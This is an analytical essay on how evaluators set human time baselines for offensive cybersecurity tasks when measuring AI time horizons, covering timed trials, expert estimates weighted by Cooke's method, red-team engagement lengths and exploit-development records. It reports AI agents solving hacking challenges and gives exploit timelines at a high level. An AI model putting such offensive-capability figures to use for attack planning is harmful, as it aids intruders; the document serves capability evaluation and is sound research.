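Professionals are expensive, and people with less expertise are easier to recruit. The largest experiment to time such people is *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026), a randomized trial by the research organization RAND, commissioned by AISI. The trial gave 157 novices and technically skilled people three chains of hacking challenges, and half of the participants had AI chatbots. It was meant to measure how much AI helps less skilled attackers, and non-experts are the right people for that question.

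They are less useful for setting an expert's time. Nearly everyone failed the harder chains, with or without AI. In a follow-up, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to the coding agent Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. The agent solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, while the human participants had eight hours.

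The failures show that these participants usually needed more than eight hours, if they could finish at all. An expert might need only 40 minutes, so the failures don't establish that the agent completed tasks of more than eight hours in METR's sense. A time horizon based on the failures could be far too long.

Comparing speeds only among those who finished can also mislead. Aguirre and colleagues found that novices who completed a challenge were 2.2 times as fast with AI as without, and technical participants 1.4 times as fast, though neither difference was statistically significant. AI also raised the share of novices who completed the easiest chain by 18 percentage points. Some of these extra finishers were probably weaker and slower than the novices who finished without it, in which case the ratio understates how much AI sped people up. Randomization makes the full groups comparable,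 but not those who finished. METR keeps only successful times, which can cause the same problem when two pools of contractors have different success rates.

Non-experts' times would be more informative if a few experts did the same tasks. The evaluator could then see how quickly times fall with skill, and whether they fall by a similar factor on every task. If they did, the evaluator could estimate expert times by scaling the times of many non-experts, who are cheaper to hire. This would not work for tasks that non-experts never finish, which are the ones where evaluators most need human times.

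### Cost, scarce experts, secrecy and small samples

Thomas Kwa said in a reply to abstractapplic that METR had spent over $150,000 on timing people by May 2025, not counting the cost of the tasks and infrastructure. He wished METR had timed people on every task, but expected it to switch to a different way of judging safety before that happened.

Security specialists can cost more. Lin and colleagues paid about $200 an hour, while the average American penetration tester's salary works out to roughly $60 an hour. At $200, three successful attempts at each of 30 eight-hour tasks would cost $144,000. If half of all attempts failed after a similar time, the total would be about twice that. A large AI developer could easily afford this, and it can reuse the times for every later model until the tasks leak or become too easy.

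Evaluators have nonetheless timed few people on long tasks. When METR (2026) enlarged its suite, the number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but the number that people had been timed on fell from six to five. Those five may all be RE-Bench tasks, since the suite has exactly five of them and METR counts each as eight hours because that was the time limit. If so, no HCAST task that long has a measured human time. AISI has also timed experts on only part of its suite.

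A larger budget also cannot quickly increase the number of people with rare skills. In the ARTEMIS study, participants rated themselves from 0 to 10 on several kinds of hacking. The median was 8 for attacking websites but only 4.5 for exploiting compiled programs. Most held respected certifications or had found serious flaws in widely used software, yet many would have been the wrong people to time on a memory-corruption exploit. If an evaluator hires penetration testers without matching them to the task, the testers' times will reflect unfamiliarity with the specialty as well as the length of the work. Kwa and colleagues try to match contractors to tasks, but acknowledge that the matching is unlikely to be perfect.

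Such problems are harder for outsiders to detect because METR keeps most tasks private so that developers don't train models on them. Other researchers therefore can't attempt the tasks and check the times. METR does publish its data and analysis code, so others can at least recalculate the horizons. METR (2026) also repeated its analysis without the public tasks. Most models' 50% horizons changed by no more than 5–10%, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell from about 12 hours to just over 7, mainly because the model had done well on the public RE-Bench tasks.

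Timing people also makes tasks harder to keep secret, since everyone who attempts a task learns its contents. abstractapplic points out that METR would have had little way of knowing if a contributor had reused a task's ideas elsewhere. The risk is more serious when a task uses a real, unpatched vulnerability, because each additional person timed could exploit it. Synthetic targets avoid this danger but are less realistic.

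Small samples are the easiest problem to quantify. METR compared the times of people who succeeded at the same task and found that about 80% were within a factor of 3 of the task's estimated true time. For expert estimates the factor was about 4, so timing one person is only slightly more accurate than asking a specialist for an estimate. More successes reduce the random error. By METR's figures, the geometric mean of three successful times should be within a factor of 1.8 about 80% of the time, and the geometric mean of six within a factor of 1.5.

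These figures are calculated as if the average successful time were the true time, so they exclude the bias from dropping failures. In the six-person example, hiring sixty more people with the same mix of times would give a very precise METR baseline of 6 hours, even though the median person would still need more than 9.

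## Asking experts to estimate the time

Evaluators ask experts to estimate how long a task would take a person when timing people costs too much or nobody finishes. The expert reads the task, and often its solution, and judges how long someone of a given skill level would need. Kwa and colleagues used estimates for tasks in METR's original suite that no contractor had completed. The harder attack chains in the RAND trial would also need estimates, because almost everyone Aguirre and colleagues recruited failed them.

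Asking experts to estimate how long a task takes is much cheaper than timing people. Lyptus Research, a non-profit group in Australia, produced a time horizon for offensive security in 2026 using 291 tasks. Its co-founder Sean Peters listed the group's costs on a Manifund funding page, *3 months career transition into AI safety research software engineering*, including about $10,000 for the participating experts, or about $34 per task. At the $200 an hour that professionals received in the ARTEMIS study, a single four-hour attempt at one task would cost $800.

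Estimates also aren't much less accurate than timing one person. METR's error factors are 4 for an estimate and 3 for timing one person. If ten experts made independent errors, the geometric mean of their estimates would usually be within a factor of about 1.5, as accurate as timing six people who succeed. But experts who read the same solution probably make some of the same mistakes. If they shared half of the variance in their errors (on a logarithmic scale), the mean of ten estimates would only be within a factor of 2.8, and adding a hundred more experts would barely improve it.

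METR's timed baselines leave out people who fail the task, but an estimate can also account for them. An evaluator can ask an expert how long it would take for half of all qualified people to finish, counting those who never would in the total.

Evaluators can check estimates by timing people on some of the tasks, ideally chosen at random. METR's estimated tasks include the ones its contractors couldn't complete, so accurate estimates for the timed tasks wouldn't show that the other estimates were accurate.

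Experts' estimates depend on what the evaluator asks. An expert who hears only "a skilled human" might picture anyone from a recent graduate to the winner of a major contest. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025), ten offensive security experts at Google estimated how much effort a Google security expert of median skill, working without AI, would need to replicate thirteen major historical attacks. The researchers split each attack into phases, and the experts gave a range of human-days for each phase. Every expert covered two attacks, so seven attacks got two estimates and six got one. When an attack had two estimates, each expert read the other's reasoning and could revise their own figures.

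### The Lyptus Research study

The study grew out of *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity* (Peters, 2025), a research note that relied heavily on AI-assisted time estimates. In a follow-up, *Extending cyber task horizons* (2025), Peters planned to pay a security professional for estimates and reconcile them with first solve times where available. The plan also added two benchmarks based on vulnerabilities in real software, because all the longer tasks in the first note came from CTF contests.

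The finished study involved ten professionals. Lyptus Research's recruitment notice, *Cybersecurity Experts, AI Time-Horizons*, offered up to $100 an hour for at least 6 to 12 hours of work on tasks matched to each person's skills, with over 30 hours for people who were an especially good match. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Cybersecurity Tasks*, a talk by one of the collaborators (Miller, 2026), describes both people and models attempting tasks of increasing length, so the human times draw on real attempts as well as judgement.

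The attempts can't have covered many of the longer tasks. At $100 an hour, $10,000 pays for 100 hours. Even if all ten people had worked for 30 hours each, partly as volunteers or at lower rates, they could have made only 75 four-hour attempts. Most of the long tasks therefore probably have estimated times. This is consistent with the AI research newsletter *Import AI 452* (Clark, 2026), which describes time estimates that the ten professionals calibrated.

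Neither Clark nor The Decoder reports how many tasks people completed, how Lyptus combined the professionals' judgements, or how well those judgements agreed with each other and with measured times. Lyptus has released its data, so other researchers can investigate these questions.

The rule for reconciling estimates with first solve times could matter a lot. Suppose the first team solved a challenge in 50 minutes and a professional estimates four hours. Both figures could be right, since the first is the time of the fastest of many teams and the second is the time an ordinary specialist would need working alone. Their geometric mean is 1 hour 50 minutes, which is not a good estimate of either time.

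*Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, an unsigned web summary of the study, gives the range of human times in each of the seven benchmarks.

| Benchmark | What the solver does | Shortest | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyBashBench | Write short terminal commands | 5 sec | 5.6 min |
| NL2Bash | Turn plain English into terminal commands | 9.5 sec | 18 min |
| InterCode-CTF | Solve picoCTF challenges | 4.5 min | 41 min |
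| NYU CTF | Solve challenges from CSAW, a student contest | 35 min | 6.8 h |
| *Cybench* | Solve professional-level contest challenges | 37 min | 6.3 h |
| CVE-Bench | Exploit known vulnerabilities in real web applications | 2.4 h | 4.6 h |
| CyberGym | Trigger known memory bugs in real programs | 2.8 h | 6.5 h |

Clark quotes the main results from Lyptus's report. The 50% horizon was 3.1 hours for GPT-5.3 Codex and 3.2 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Horizons doubled every 9.8 months for models released since 2019, and every 5.7 months for those released since 2024. The two models were above both trend lines, so even the faster trend understated the latest progress. GPT-2's horizon in 2019 was 30 seconds, so horizons doubled about eight and a half times in seven years. The best model with publicly available weights, GLM-5, was 5.7 months behind, or one doubling on the recent trend.

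These horizons are for a budget of two million tokens per task. With ten million, GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon rises to 10.5 hours, a gain that would take about ten months at the recent pace of progress. Lyptus's researchers therefore think they are still underestimating how fast models are improving.

The 10.5-hour figure is less reliable than the 3.1-hour one. If the ranges in the table are right, no task in the study takes a human longer than 6.8 hours, so the 10.5-hour figure comes from extending the fitted curve past the longest task. According to the web summary, Lyptus re-ran only the tasks the model had failed. This gave the model a second attempt at tasks it had failed by chance without retesting those it had passed by chance, so some of the gain could come from the extra attempt instead of the extra tokens. Re-running every task with the larger budget would separate the two effects.

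### Weighting experts by their past accuracy

Security researchers were using more formal methods to collect estimates long before they were needed for AI. In about 2012, Sommestad, Holm and Ekstedt published expert estimates of the effort a penetration tester needs to find a zero-day, a vulnerability the software's maker doesn't know about. The estimates covered 16 types of project, one for each combination of four security measures being present or absent. For every type, the experts thought two weeks would be enough for a 50% chance of finding a severe vulnerability. For some types, they thought one ordinary working week would give a 95% chance of finding a zero-day. Each measure increased the estimated effort, but not dramatically.

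Holm, Ekstedt and Sommestad (2013), in *Effort Estimates on Web Application Vulnerability Discovery*, asked a similar question about input validation flaws, such as a login form that passes typed text to a database unchecked. They varied which measures the developers had used, including security training and safer programming interfaces.

Sommestad and colleagues related search time to the probability of finding a flaw, which suits vulnerability research because a searcher may find something in the first hour or never. But evaluators who want a single human time have to choose a probability. If each hour of searching has the same chance of finding a flaw, reaching a 95% chance takes 4.3 times as long as reaching 50%. The 50% time is more comparable to METR's baselines, which are geometric means, because the geometric mean of log-normal times is also their median.

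Sommestad and colleagues used Cooke's method, also called the classical model, to combine their experts' answers. It gives more weight to experts who do well on questions with known answers. *Expert Elicitation* (Colson and Cooke, 2018) explains that people ask for expert judgement when data are missing, so they can't check the answers directly, but they can check how the same experts do on similar questions. For hacking times, tasks that the evaluator has already timed would make natural test questions, as long as the experts don't know the results.

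For each question, an expert gives three times: one that the true time has a 5% chance of falling below, a median, and one that it has a 5% chance of exceeding. These divide the possible times into four bands. If the expert's uncertainty is realistic, about 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true times should fall in the four bands. Let p₁ to p₄ be these expected shares, s₁ to s₄ the observed shares, and n the number of questions. The mismatch is

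D = Σ sᵢ · ln(sᵢ / pᵢ)

where a band with no true times in it adds zero. For a well-calibrated expert, 2nD approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. The calibration score is the probability that such an expert would have a 2nD at least as large as the one observed. It is close to 1 for a good match and close to 0 for a bad one.

An expert could score well on calibration by giving very wide ranges, so the method also calculates an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges. In the usual version, which Hanea and Nane describe in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*, an expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, and experts whose calibration falls below a cutoff get no weight.

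In this invented example, three experts estimate ten tasks that the evaluator has already timed. The cutoff is 0.05.

| Expert | True times in the four bands | Calibration | Information | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 | 1.0 | 0.83 | 83% |
| Ben | 0, 3, 3, 4 | 0.008 | 2.0 | 0.016 | 0 |
| Cleo | 0, 5, 5, 0 | 0.55 | 0.3 | 0.17 | 17% |

Ben gives narrow ranges, and four of the ten tasks took longer than his upper limit. His D is 0.4 · ln(0.4/0.05) + 0.6 · ln(0.3/0.45), or 0.59. Multiplying by 20 gives 11.8, and a well-calibrated expert would get a value that large less than 1% of the time. Cleo's ranges always contain the actual time but are too wide to be very useful.

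The evaluator now asks how likely it is that an untimed exploit would take a professional more than eight hours. Ana says 40%, Ben 1% and Cleo 50%. Equal weights give 30%. Cooke's weights give 0.83 × 40% + 0.17 × 50%, or 42%. The evaluator can repeat this for every length of time to get a full probability distribution, then use its median as the human time baseline.

Past expert panels suggest that the weighting helps. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) compared ways of getting a single prediction from a panel. Taking the median of the experts' combined distributions was 29% better than simply averaging their medians when the experts had equal weights, and 43% better when they were weighted by performance. An evaluator with no test questions could therefore get much of the benefit by asking experts for ranges and combining those.

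Ten test questions are very few. If one more of the true times had been above Ana's upper limit instead of just below it, her calibration score would have dropped from 0.83 to 0.31. The test questions also have to resemble the tasks that need estimates, but in this field the timed tasks are mostly short and the untimed ones are often long. Someone who is good at judging one-hour web challenges may be bad at judging a week of work on a memory-corruption exploit.

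Estimates also depend on who is on the panel. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) tests whether language models can replace panels of cyber risk experts. In one comparison, two human panels gave probabilities that differed by an average of 16.6 percentage points. They were estimating risk rather than time, but two panels estimating exploit times could easily disagree as much. If both panels answered the same test questions, an evaluator would have at least some basis for deciding which to trust.

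### How time estimates go wrong

Averaging estimates from more experts reduces random errors but not shared biases. One such bias is anchoring, in which people's estimates shift towards a number they have just seen. Seeing first solve times would tend to make experts' estimates for an ordinary professional too short. The resulting agreement between the estimates and the solve times could also be mistaken for independent confirmation. Evaluators can avoid this by collecting estimates before showing experts the first solve times, and recording any later revisions separately.

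Knowing the solution also makes a task look shorter. A write-up might describe an exploit in twenty lines and leave out the two days its author spent on approaches that didn't work. But an expert who hasn't seen the solution may not know what the task involves, so hiding it isn't always better. A compromise would be to give the expert a record of a real attempt, including the dead ends.

*FrontierFinance* (2026), a benchmark of long financial tasks, compared estimated and actual times. A professional who had helped design the tasks estimated that they would take 8 to 16 hours, with an average of 12.5. The analysts who did them took 6.5 to 35 hours and averaged over 18, so the estimates were about 31% too low. *FrontierFinance* attributes this partly to the estimator imagining efficient work in a familiar routine. The analysts also spent extra time following detailed scoring rules and preparing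 presentations. The 31% gap therefore doesn't measure optimism alone, and there is no reason to expect the same figure for hacking.

People don't always underestimate how long a task will take. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), participants predicted that short, simple tasks would take them 99 seconds on their own, and the tasks took 93.7 seconds. Participants could imagine doing these tasks from start to finish, which is rarely true of writing an exploit for an unfamiliar program.

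The same participants were much worse at predicting their times with AI. They expected to take 43.3 seconds but took 86.2. This could affect security estimates too, because an expert who usually works with an AI assistant has to imagine working without it. If experts think AI saves them more time than it does, they will overestimate how long the unaided work would take.

Experts may also overestimate the time needed for short tasks and underestimate it for long ones. The longest task in *FrontierFinance* took more than five times as long as the shortest, but the highest estimate was only twice the lowest.

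A narrow range isn't necessarily a mistake. If an expert can't tell which of ten similar-looking bugs will be hard to exploit, it is reasonable to give all ten roughly the same time. The individual estimates will be wrong, but their average can be right. It becomes a bias if the tasks with long estimates typically take even longer, and the tasks with short estimates take less time than the expert thought. An evaluator can test for this on the timed tasks by fitting

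ln(actual time) = a + c · ln(estimated time)

If the estimates are unbiased, a is 0 and c is 1. If they are compressed, c is greater than 1. Suppose tasks estimated at 30 minutes typically take 15 minutes, and tasks estimated at 4 hours typically take 8 hours. Then c is 1.67, and the corrected time for a task estimated at 8 hours is about 25 hours. This correction assumes the same relationship holds for tasks longer than any that have been timed.

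The human times in the Lyptus study look too close together. The longest CVE-Bench time is only twice the shortest, and the longest CyberGym time is 2.3 times the shortest. Real vulnerabilities surely vary more than that. When two people succeed at the same task, their times often differ by more than that. Perhaps the professionals couldn't tell the easy bugs from the hard ones.

The *Cybench* times are also closer together in the Lyptus study. The longest is about 10 times the shortest, whereas the longest first solve time was about 750 times the shortest. Some of this narrowing probably corrects distortions in the first solve times, but the range may now be too narrow. The shortest Lyptus time is 37 minutes, and no professional should need that long for the easiest *Cybench* task, which takes one standard command. Either Lyptus left that task out or the time it gives is much too long.

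There is little direct evidence on how estimated times for exploitation tasks compare with actual ones. METR's comparison covers its whole task suite, most of which isn't about security. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, chelsea, provides indirect evidence by measuring how well human times predicted the difficulty of METR's HCAST tasks for models. The human times explained 48% of the variation across all 97 tasks, but only 41% without the 21 tasks that had estimated times.

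So the estimates didn't weaken the relationship, as mostly noisy estimates would have. But this is weak evidence that they were accurate. If the estimated tasks are mainly the longest and hardest, including them would strengthen the correlation even if every estimate were too low by a factor of three. METR's estimators may also have had some idea of which tasks models found hard. *BRIDGE* (2026) relies on the same relationship to infer human times from models' results.

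AISI acknowledges that its expert estimates could be too high or too low. It has already timed people on some of its tasks, so it could check the estimates by asking experts who haven't seen those times to estimate the same tasks. It could then publish the differences by task length and type of skill.

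## Using records of red-team engagements and intrusions

Expert estimates are hardest to check for attacks that take days or weeks, because evaluators have almost no measured times of that length. Some professionals do spend weeks on attacks in red-team engagements, where an organization hires them to break into its live systems as a real adversary would, usually without warning the staff who defend those systems. They have to get past working defences and complete the whole path from outside the network to something valuable, whereas most test tasks cover one step on a machine that nobody is guarding.

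At least up to early 2025, AI use also distorted records of these engagements less than it distorted contest leaderboards. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) had researchers interview 18 organizations in early 2025, most of them with red teams. DSIT's *Commercial offensive cyber capabilities* (2025) reports that most interviewees were sceptical of AI and relied on manual work by specialists. It also reports that the red teams imitate real attackers as closely as commercial costs allow.

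### How long regulated tests last

The best-documented durations come from European finance. TIBER-EU is a framework for testing financial firms with controlled attacks based on intelligence about their likely attackers. *The Big TIBER Encyclopedia* (2024), by NVISO, a company that runs these tests, gives about 6 weeks for gathering intelligence and about 12 for the attack. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), an EU law, now requires selected firms to undergo such a test at least every three years, and its detailed rules (European Union, 2025) set a minimum of 12 weeks for the active attack.

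The length of a test with a 12-week minimum doesn't measure how difficult it was, because a team that reached all its goals in the second week would still have a 12-week test on record. NVISO finds that the attack phase lasts about the same time from one exercise to the next, as one would expect if the contract sets its length. Banks surely differ more than that in how hard they are to break into.

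The 12 weeks also include time when the testers aren't attacking and progress they made with help. They consult the firm and the authority at critical points. If they get stuck, the firm can give them a "leg-up", such as access they couldn't get themselves. If a test runs into serious trouble, the EU rules allow the testers to finish it together with the defenders, and this time counts towards the minimum. The European Central Bank's *TIBER-EU SSM Implementation Guide* (2025), written for the large banks it supervises, describes the aim as a learning experience for the bank, and these arrangements suit that aim.

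The rules don't specify the team's size or how much of each week its members spend on the test, so the twelve-week period can't be converted directly into working time. Twelve weeks is 2,016 elapsed hours, of which one full-time tester would work about 480. A team of three would work 1,440 person-hours, or 720 if each member spent half the week on other clients. Any of these totals would cover several attack scenarios, so none of them is the time for one task.

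### Students who logged their attacks

*Data Collection for Security Fault Forecasting* (Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues, 1993) describes an older experiment that set out to measure effort directly. The researchers let students attack a working system at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, with 22 workstations sharing one file server, and asked them to report all the effort they spent, including time away from the keyboard. They argued that elapsed time is the wrong variable for deliberate attacks, because time when nobody is attacking is no evidence of a system's resistance.

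Each student was supposed to work at least three to five days over two to four weeks. The experiment ran for seven weeks, and 13 students sent in 37 attack reports and 25 breach reports. If all 13 had worked three to five eight-hour days, the total would be 312 to 520 person-hours, or about 12 to 21 hours per reported breach.

That figure is rough, even though the experiment was designed to produce it. Some students announced an attack and never reported what happened, so their effort on it is unknown. Students also counted breaches differently. Several took over a workstation and then used it to take over the server, which some reported as one breach and others as two.

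Automated work also makes it unclear how many hours to count, as scans did in the ARTEMIS study. In one attack, a password-guessing program ran for about 24 hours on all 22 workstations and revealed seven passwords. That is about 528 machine-hours, but starting the program might have taken a student only a few minutes. The human time baseline for this attack could therefore be a few minutes or a day, depending on whether it includes the program's running time.

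Chalmers later made the exercise part of its teaching. *A Taxonomy and Overview of Information Security Experiments* (Jonsson and Janczewski, 1997) gives its length as about four weeks and the expected effort as 40 to 80 hours. Calendar time was therefore 8 to 17 times the expected working time. The ratio would be about 4 for a tester working 40 hours a week, so an evaluator can't apply one group's conversion factor to another.

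*A quantitative model of the security intrusion process based on attacker behavior* (Jonsson and Olovsson, 1997) proposes, based on these experiments, that an attacker goes through three phases. In the learning phase, breaches are rare because the attacker doesn't know enough yet. In the standard phase, the attacker applies known methods and breaches are much more frequent. In the third phase, those methods have run out and the attacker has to invent new ones, so breaches become rare again.

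In the standard phase, the times between breaches followed an exponential distribution. If the average time is μ, the chance of a breach within t hours is

P(T ≤ t) = 1 − exp(−t/μ)

The chance of success in the next hour is then the same however long the attacker has already worked. This is plausible for someone going through a list of known tricks, but less so for someone writing a difficult exploit, where each day's work usually builds on the last.

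A later paper on time to compromise gives an average of about four hours for a pair of non-professional attackers. If the times follow an exponential distribution, half of the breaches would come within 2.8 hours. The geometric mean, which METR uses, would be 2.2 hours, or 56% of the average.

The students chose what to attack next, so neither number measures how long a set task takes. In the 1993 pilot, about two thirds of the methods were standard. The most popular was to restart a workstation in a mode that makes the user its administrator, and all nine students who tried it succeeded. The four-hour average describes how often attackers succeed when they can pick the easiest remaining target. It gives little guidance on the innovative phase, which contains the long tasks.

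### A formula for time to compromise

*Time-to-Compromise Model for Cyber Risk Reduction Estimation* (McQueen, Boyer and colleagues, 2005) reports the four-hour average. The researchers worked at Idaho National Laboratory and wanted to know how much a set of security fixes had helped an industrial control system. Their model has three cases.

1. The attacker already has an exploit for one of the component's known vulnerabilities. This takes one working day on average, and the times follow a beta distribution that ends at five days.
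2. The component has known vulnerabilities, but the attacker has no exploit ready. The attacker tries to find or write one for each vulnerability in turn, at an average of 5.8 days per try. The times follow a gamma distribution, which has no upper limit.
3. No known vulnerability works, so the attacker waits for a new one or finds it. New vulnerabilities appear every 30.4 days on average, with exponential gaps.

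The chance of the first case is

P₁ = 1 − exp(−v · m / 9447)

where v is the number of known vulnerabilities on the component, m is the number of exploits the attacker has ready, and 9,447 is the number of vulnerabilities in a public database at the time. If t₁, t₂ and t₃ are the average times in the three cases, and u is the chance that the attacker can't use any of the known vulnerabilities, the expected time is

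T = P₁ · t₁ + (1 − P₁)(1 − u) · t₂ + (1 − P₁) · u · t₃

The system's weakest component had 19 known vulnerabilities before the fixes. The last column below is for the same component with none.

| Attacker | Exploits ready | Share of vulnerabilities usable | Days with 19 known | Days with none known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 50 | 15% | 55.5 | 193.4 |
| Beginner | 150 | 30% | 13.2 | 92.0 |
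| Intermediate | 250 | 55% | 6.5 | 45.9 |
| Expert | 450 | 100% | 2.9 | 21.0 |

For an expert, P₁ is 60%, u is zero because an expert can use every vulnerability, and the first try always works. T is therefore 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 5.8, which reproduces the result of 2.9 days.

About four fifths of those 2.9 days comes from the 5.8-day figure, which is the average time between the announcement of a vulnerability and the appearance of exploit code for it. This is elapsed time, and it ends when anyone has an exploit. The model adds it to a working day of one attacker's time, so the total measures neither elapsed time nor working time. The expert's 21 days with no known vulnerabilities consist of 15.2 days until the next vulnerability turns up and 5.8 days until there is an exploit, and none of that time has to involve work by the expert.

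Some of the other inputs are close to guesses. McQueen and colleagues couldn't tell whether four hours was the pair's combined time or each person's, so they chose eight "somewhat arbitrarily". Using four would lower the expert's result by only 10%. The numbers of ready exploits are assumptions, and the shares of usable vulnerabilities come from one expert's judgement of 20 examples. McQueen and colleagues say they had not validated the resulting times.

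Rencelj Ling and Ekstedt updated McQueen and colleagues' time-to-compromise model for industrial equipment in *Estimating the Time-To-Compromise of Exploiting Industrial Control System Vulnerabilities*. Zieger, Freiling and Kossakowski (2018) set out to fix mathematical shortcomings in the original model in *The beta-Time-to-Compromise Metric for Practical Cyber Security Risk Estimation*. They describe time to compromise as how long a system is expected to remain uncompromised, whereas McQueen and colleagues meant it as a measure of the attacker's effort. Defenders may prefer the newer meaning, but it depends on how many attackers are interested in the system, and a human time baseline should not depend on that.

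### What happens to computers in the wild

The difference between the two meanings is largest when researchers watch computers and wait. The Register (2008) reported that the Internet Storm Centre, which monitors attacks, put the average survival time of a system on the open internet at about four minutes. Attackers were scanning automatically for weak machines. If twice as many had been scanning, the survival time would have been about two minutes, even though breaking in would have been no easier.

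Hannes Holm studied this on a much larger scale in *A Large-Scale Study of the Time Required to Compromise a Computer System* (2014), using intrusions detected on more than 260,000 computers over almost three years. A log-normal distribution fitted the times between intrusions better than an exponential distribution did. For the time to a computer's first intrusion, a Pareto distribution, which allows for some extremely long times, fitted better than the exponential.

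These results are compatible with exponential times on each computer. Suppose computer i suffers intrusions at a constant rate λᵢ, and the rates vary between computers according to a gamma distribution with shape a and rate parameter b. The share of computers with no intrusion by time t is then

P(T > t) = (1 + t/b)^(−a)

which is a form of the Pareto distribution. The very long times would belong to computers that few attackers ever reached. Holm also found that intrusions came faster on computers that had already had several. The same mixture would produce that pattern even if no computer became weaker, because the most exposed computers are the ones that reach a fifth or sixth intrusion.

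### Dwell time and breakout time

Security companies that investigate break-ins also publish dwell times and breakout times. Brandefense's *Breakout Time vs Dwell Time*, a vendor's guide, defines dwell time as how long an attacker stays inside before detection, and breakout time as how long the attacker takes to get from the first foothold to a second system.

Dwell time depends on the attacker's stealth and aims as well as on the defenders. A spy tries to stay hidden as long as possible, while an extortion gang reveals itself when it demands money, even though both may have broken in the same way and with the same effort. Bilge and Dumitras (2013) found that most attacks using zero-days stayed hidden for surprisingly long, and press reports listed on Dumitras's personal web page put the average at about ten months. Those ten months don't include the time taken to develop the exploits, which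 already worked when the attacks began.

Attackers may also hold an exploit back, so an attack can come long after the attacker was ready. Donnelly's *Researchers create cyber attack strike time formula* describes a model for deciding when to use an unknown vulnerability, with the Stuxnet attack on Iran's nuclear programme as one of its cases. In the model, the timing depends partly on the stakes.

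Breakout time is closer to a human time baseline, because the attacker's own actions mark its start and end. It still varies for reasons unrelated to skill. Brandefense points out that attackers who already have valid passwords can move quickly with the network's own administrative tools, and that automation makes them faster still. Breakout time also excludes the time spent obtaining those passwords, which may have been days.

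The figures also leave out intruders who never reached a second system, just as METR's baselines leave out contractors who failed. Intruders can abandon a difficult network for an easier one, which METR's contractors could not do within a task, so an average breakout time describes the networks where intruders did well.

### Using the records as limits

Elapsed time can still give an upper bound on the work a step took. If two intruders moved from one machine to another in 45 minutes, they spent at most 1.5 person-hours on the move, not counting earlier preparation. If a red team spends 200 person-hours without reaching a server, that gives a lower bound on the work needed to reach it, which can be used in survival analysis in the same way as a contractor's failed attempt.

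For a whole engagement, such limits are usually too loose to be useful. The three-person team's 1,440 person-hours would be an upper limit whether a goal took them 1,000 hours or 20. A tighter limit requires a log of who worked on each step and for how long, when they were waiting, and what help the client gave. The Chalmers students filled in forms before, during and after each attack, and a red team could do something similar. A client might agree to publish the hours for each step if the log didn't identify the organization or its weaknesses. A dozen such logs would let evaluators check expert estimates for attacks that take several days.

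Records of engagements also show parts of an attack that laboratory tasks omit. Red teams research their target, choose where to attack, and try not to alert the defenders. A realistic baseline should include the time this work takes, but not the time red teams spend waiting for permission, which criminals don't need.

The model's task has to involve the same work as the engagement that the human time comes from. Suppose a red team needs 100 hours to take over a network and spends half of them avoiding detection. If an evaluator builds a copy of the network with no defenders and assigns it a human time of 100 hours, a model that succeeds gets credit for 50 hours of work it did not have to do.

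## Using records of exploit development, bug bounties and time-to-exploit

Some of the hardest work in offensive security comes before an intrusion, when specialists spend weeks or months finding a flaw in a browser or operating system and turning it into a reliable exploit. The software's makers and other researchers have usually searched it for flaws already. An ordinary CTF contest can't reproduce this work, because it lasts a few days at most and its organizers plant flaws they expect someone to find. Evaluators who want human times for the hardest tasks on real software therefore have to start with the records these specialists leave behind.

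### Exploit development times from one private group

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a RAND report by Ablon and Bogart (2017), analyses the most detailed records of this kind. The data cover 207 zero-day exploits from 2002 to 2016 and came from a private research group known by the pseudonym BUSBY. Some of BUSBY's researchers had worked for governments, and governments use many of its exploits. Three analysts spent a week extracting dates from the group's code repositories and documentation.

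Development time starts when a researcher has found a vulnerability and judged it worth developing into a full exploit. It ends when the first reliable exploit is ready for a client. Ablon and Bogart had development times for 159 exploits.

| Calendar days to develop | Exploits | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 | 55 | 35% |
| 10 to 20 | 21 | 13% |
| 20 to 30 | 31 | 19% |
| 30 to 60 | 25 | 16% |
| 60 to 120 | 15 | 9% |
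| Over 120 | 12 | 8% |

The median exploit took 22 days to develop, and about half took between 6 and 37. The fastest took one day and the slowest 955. Two took two years or more because the researchers couldn't make them reliable, and one of these kept working in the laboratory but not on real targets. Ablon and Bogart found no link between development time and the type of vulnerability, the platform, the class of exploit, or whether the source code was open or closed. An evaluator therefore couldn't use these labels to estimate how long an untimed exploit would take.

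The 22 days don't include the search for the vulnerability, which BUSBY didn't record. Ablon and Bogart asked other exploit developers how long their searches took. One company said it searched for about a month on average and rarely for more than two, and another estimated two to three weeks. One group had been examining the same product for 18 months. If a month is typical, finding and exploiting a vulnerability takes more than twice as long as exploiting one that someone else has found.

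Some start dates are also too early, because the analysts used the first day of the month when the records gave only a month. This could add as many as 30 days to the recorded development time, so an exploit that took one week could appear to have taken five. It may partly explain why more exploits were recorded as taking 20 to 30 days than 10 to 20.

Accounting for unfinished work could instead raise the median. About 14% of the entries stopped at a proof of concept, which is code that shows a vulnerability is exploitable but isn't a full exploit. In about half of these cases, the researchers lacked some capability or condition that the exploit needed. Survival analysis would treat those cases like METR's failed attempts, which would raise the estimated median. In the other half, BUSBY already had enough exploits for the same software, so the decision to stop is weak evidence of how difficult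 the exploit was.

BUSBY's researchers also had advantages over a newcomer to the target. Ablon and Bogart suggest that the researchers developed exploits quickly partly because they kept attacking the same platforms and could reuse components from earlier exploits. But the researchers also had to make each exploit reliable enough for a client. Some developers test an exploit about a thousand times on every configuration, whereas a benchmark task may end the first time the exploit works.

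### Converting 22 days into person-hours

To turn a development time into working time, an evaluator has to assume how much of it people spent working:

person-hours = days worked × hours per day × number of people

Ablon and Bogart count 261 working days in a year, so 22 calendar days contain 22 × 261/365, or 15.73, working days. One person working eight hours on each of those days would spend 126 hours.

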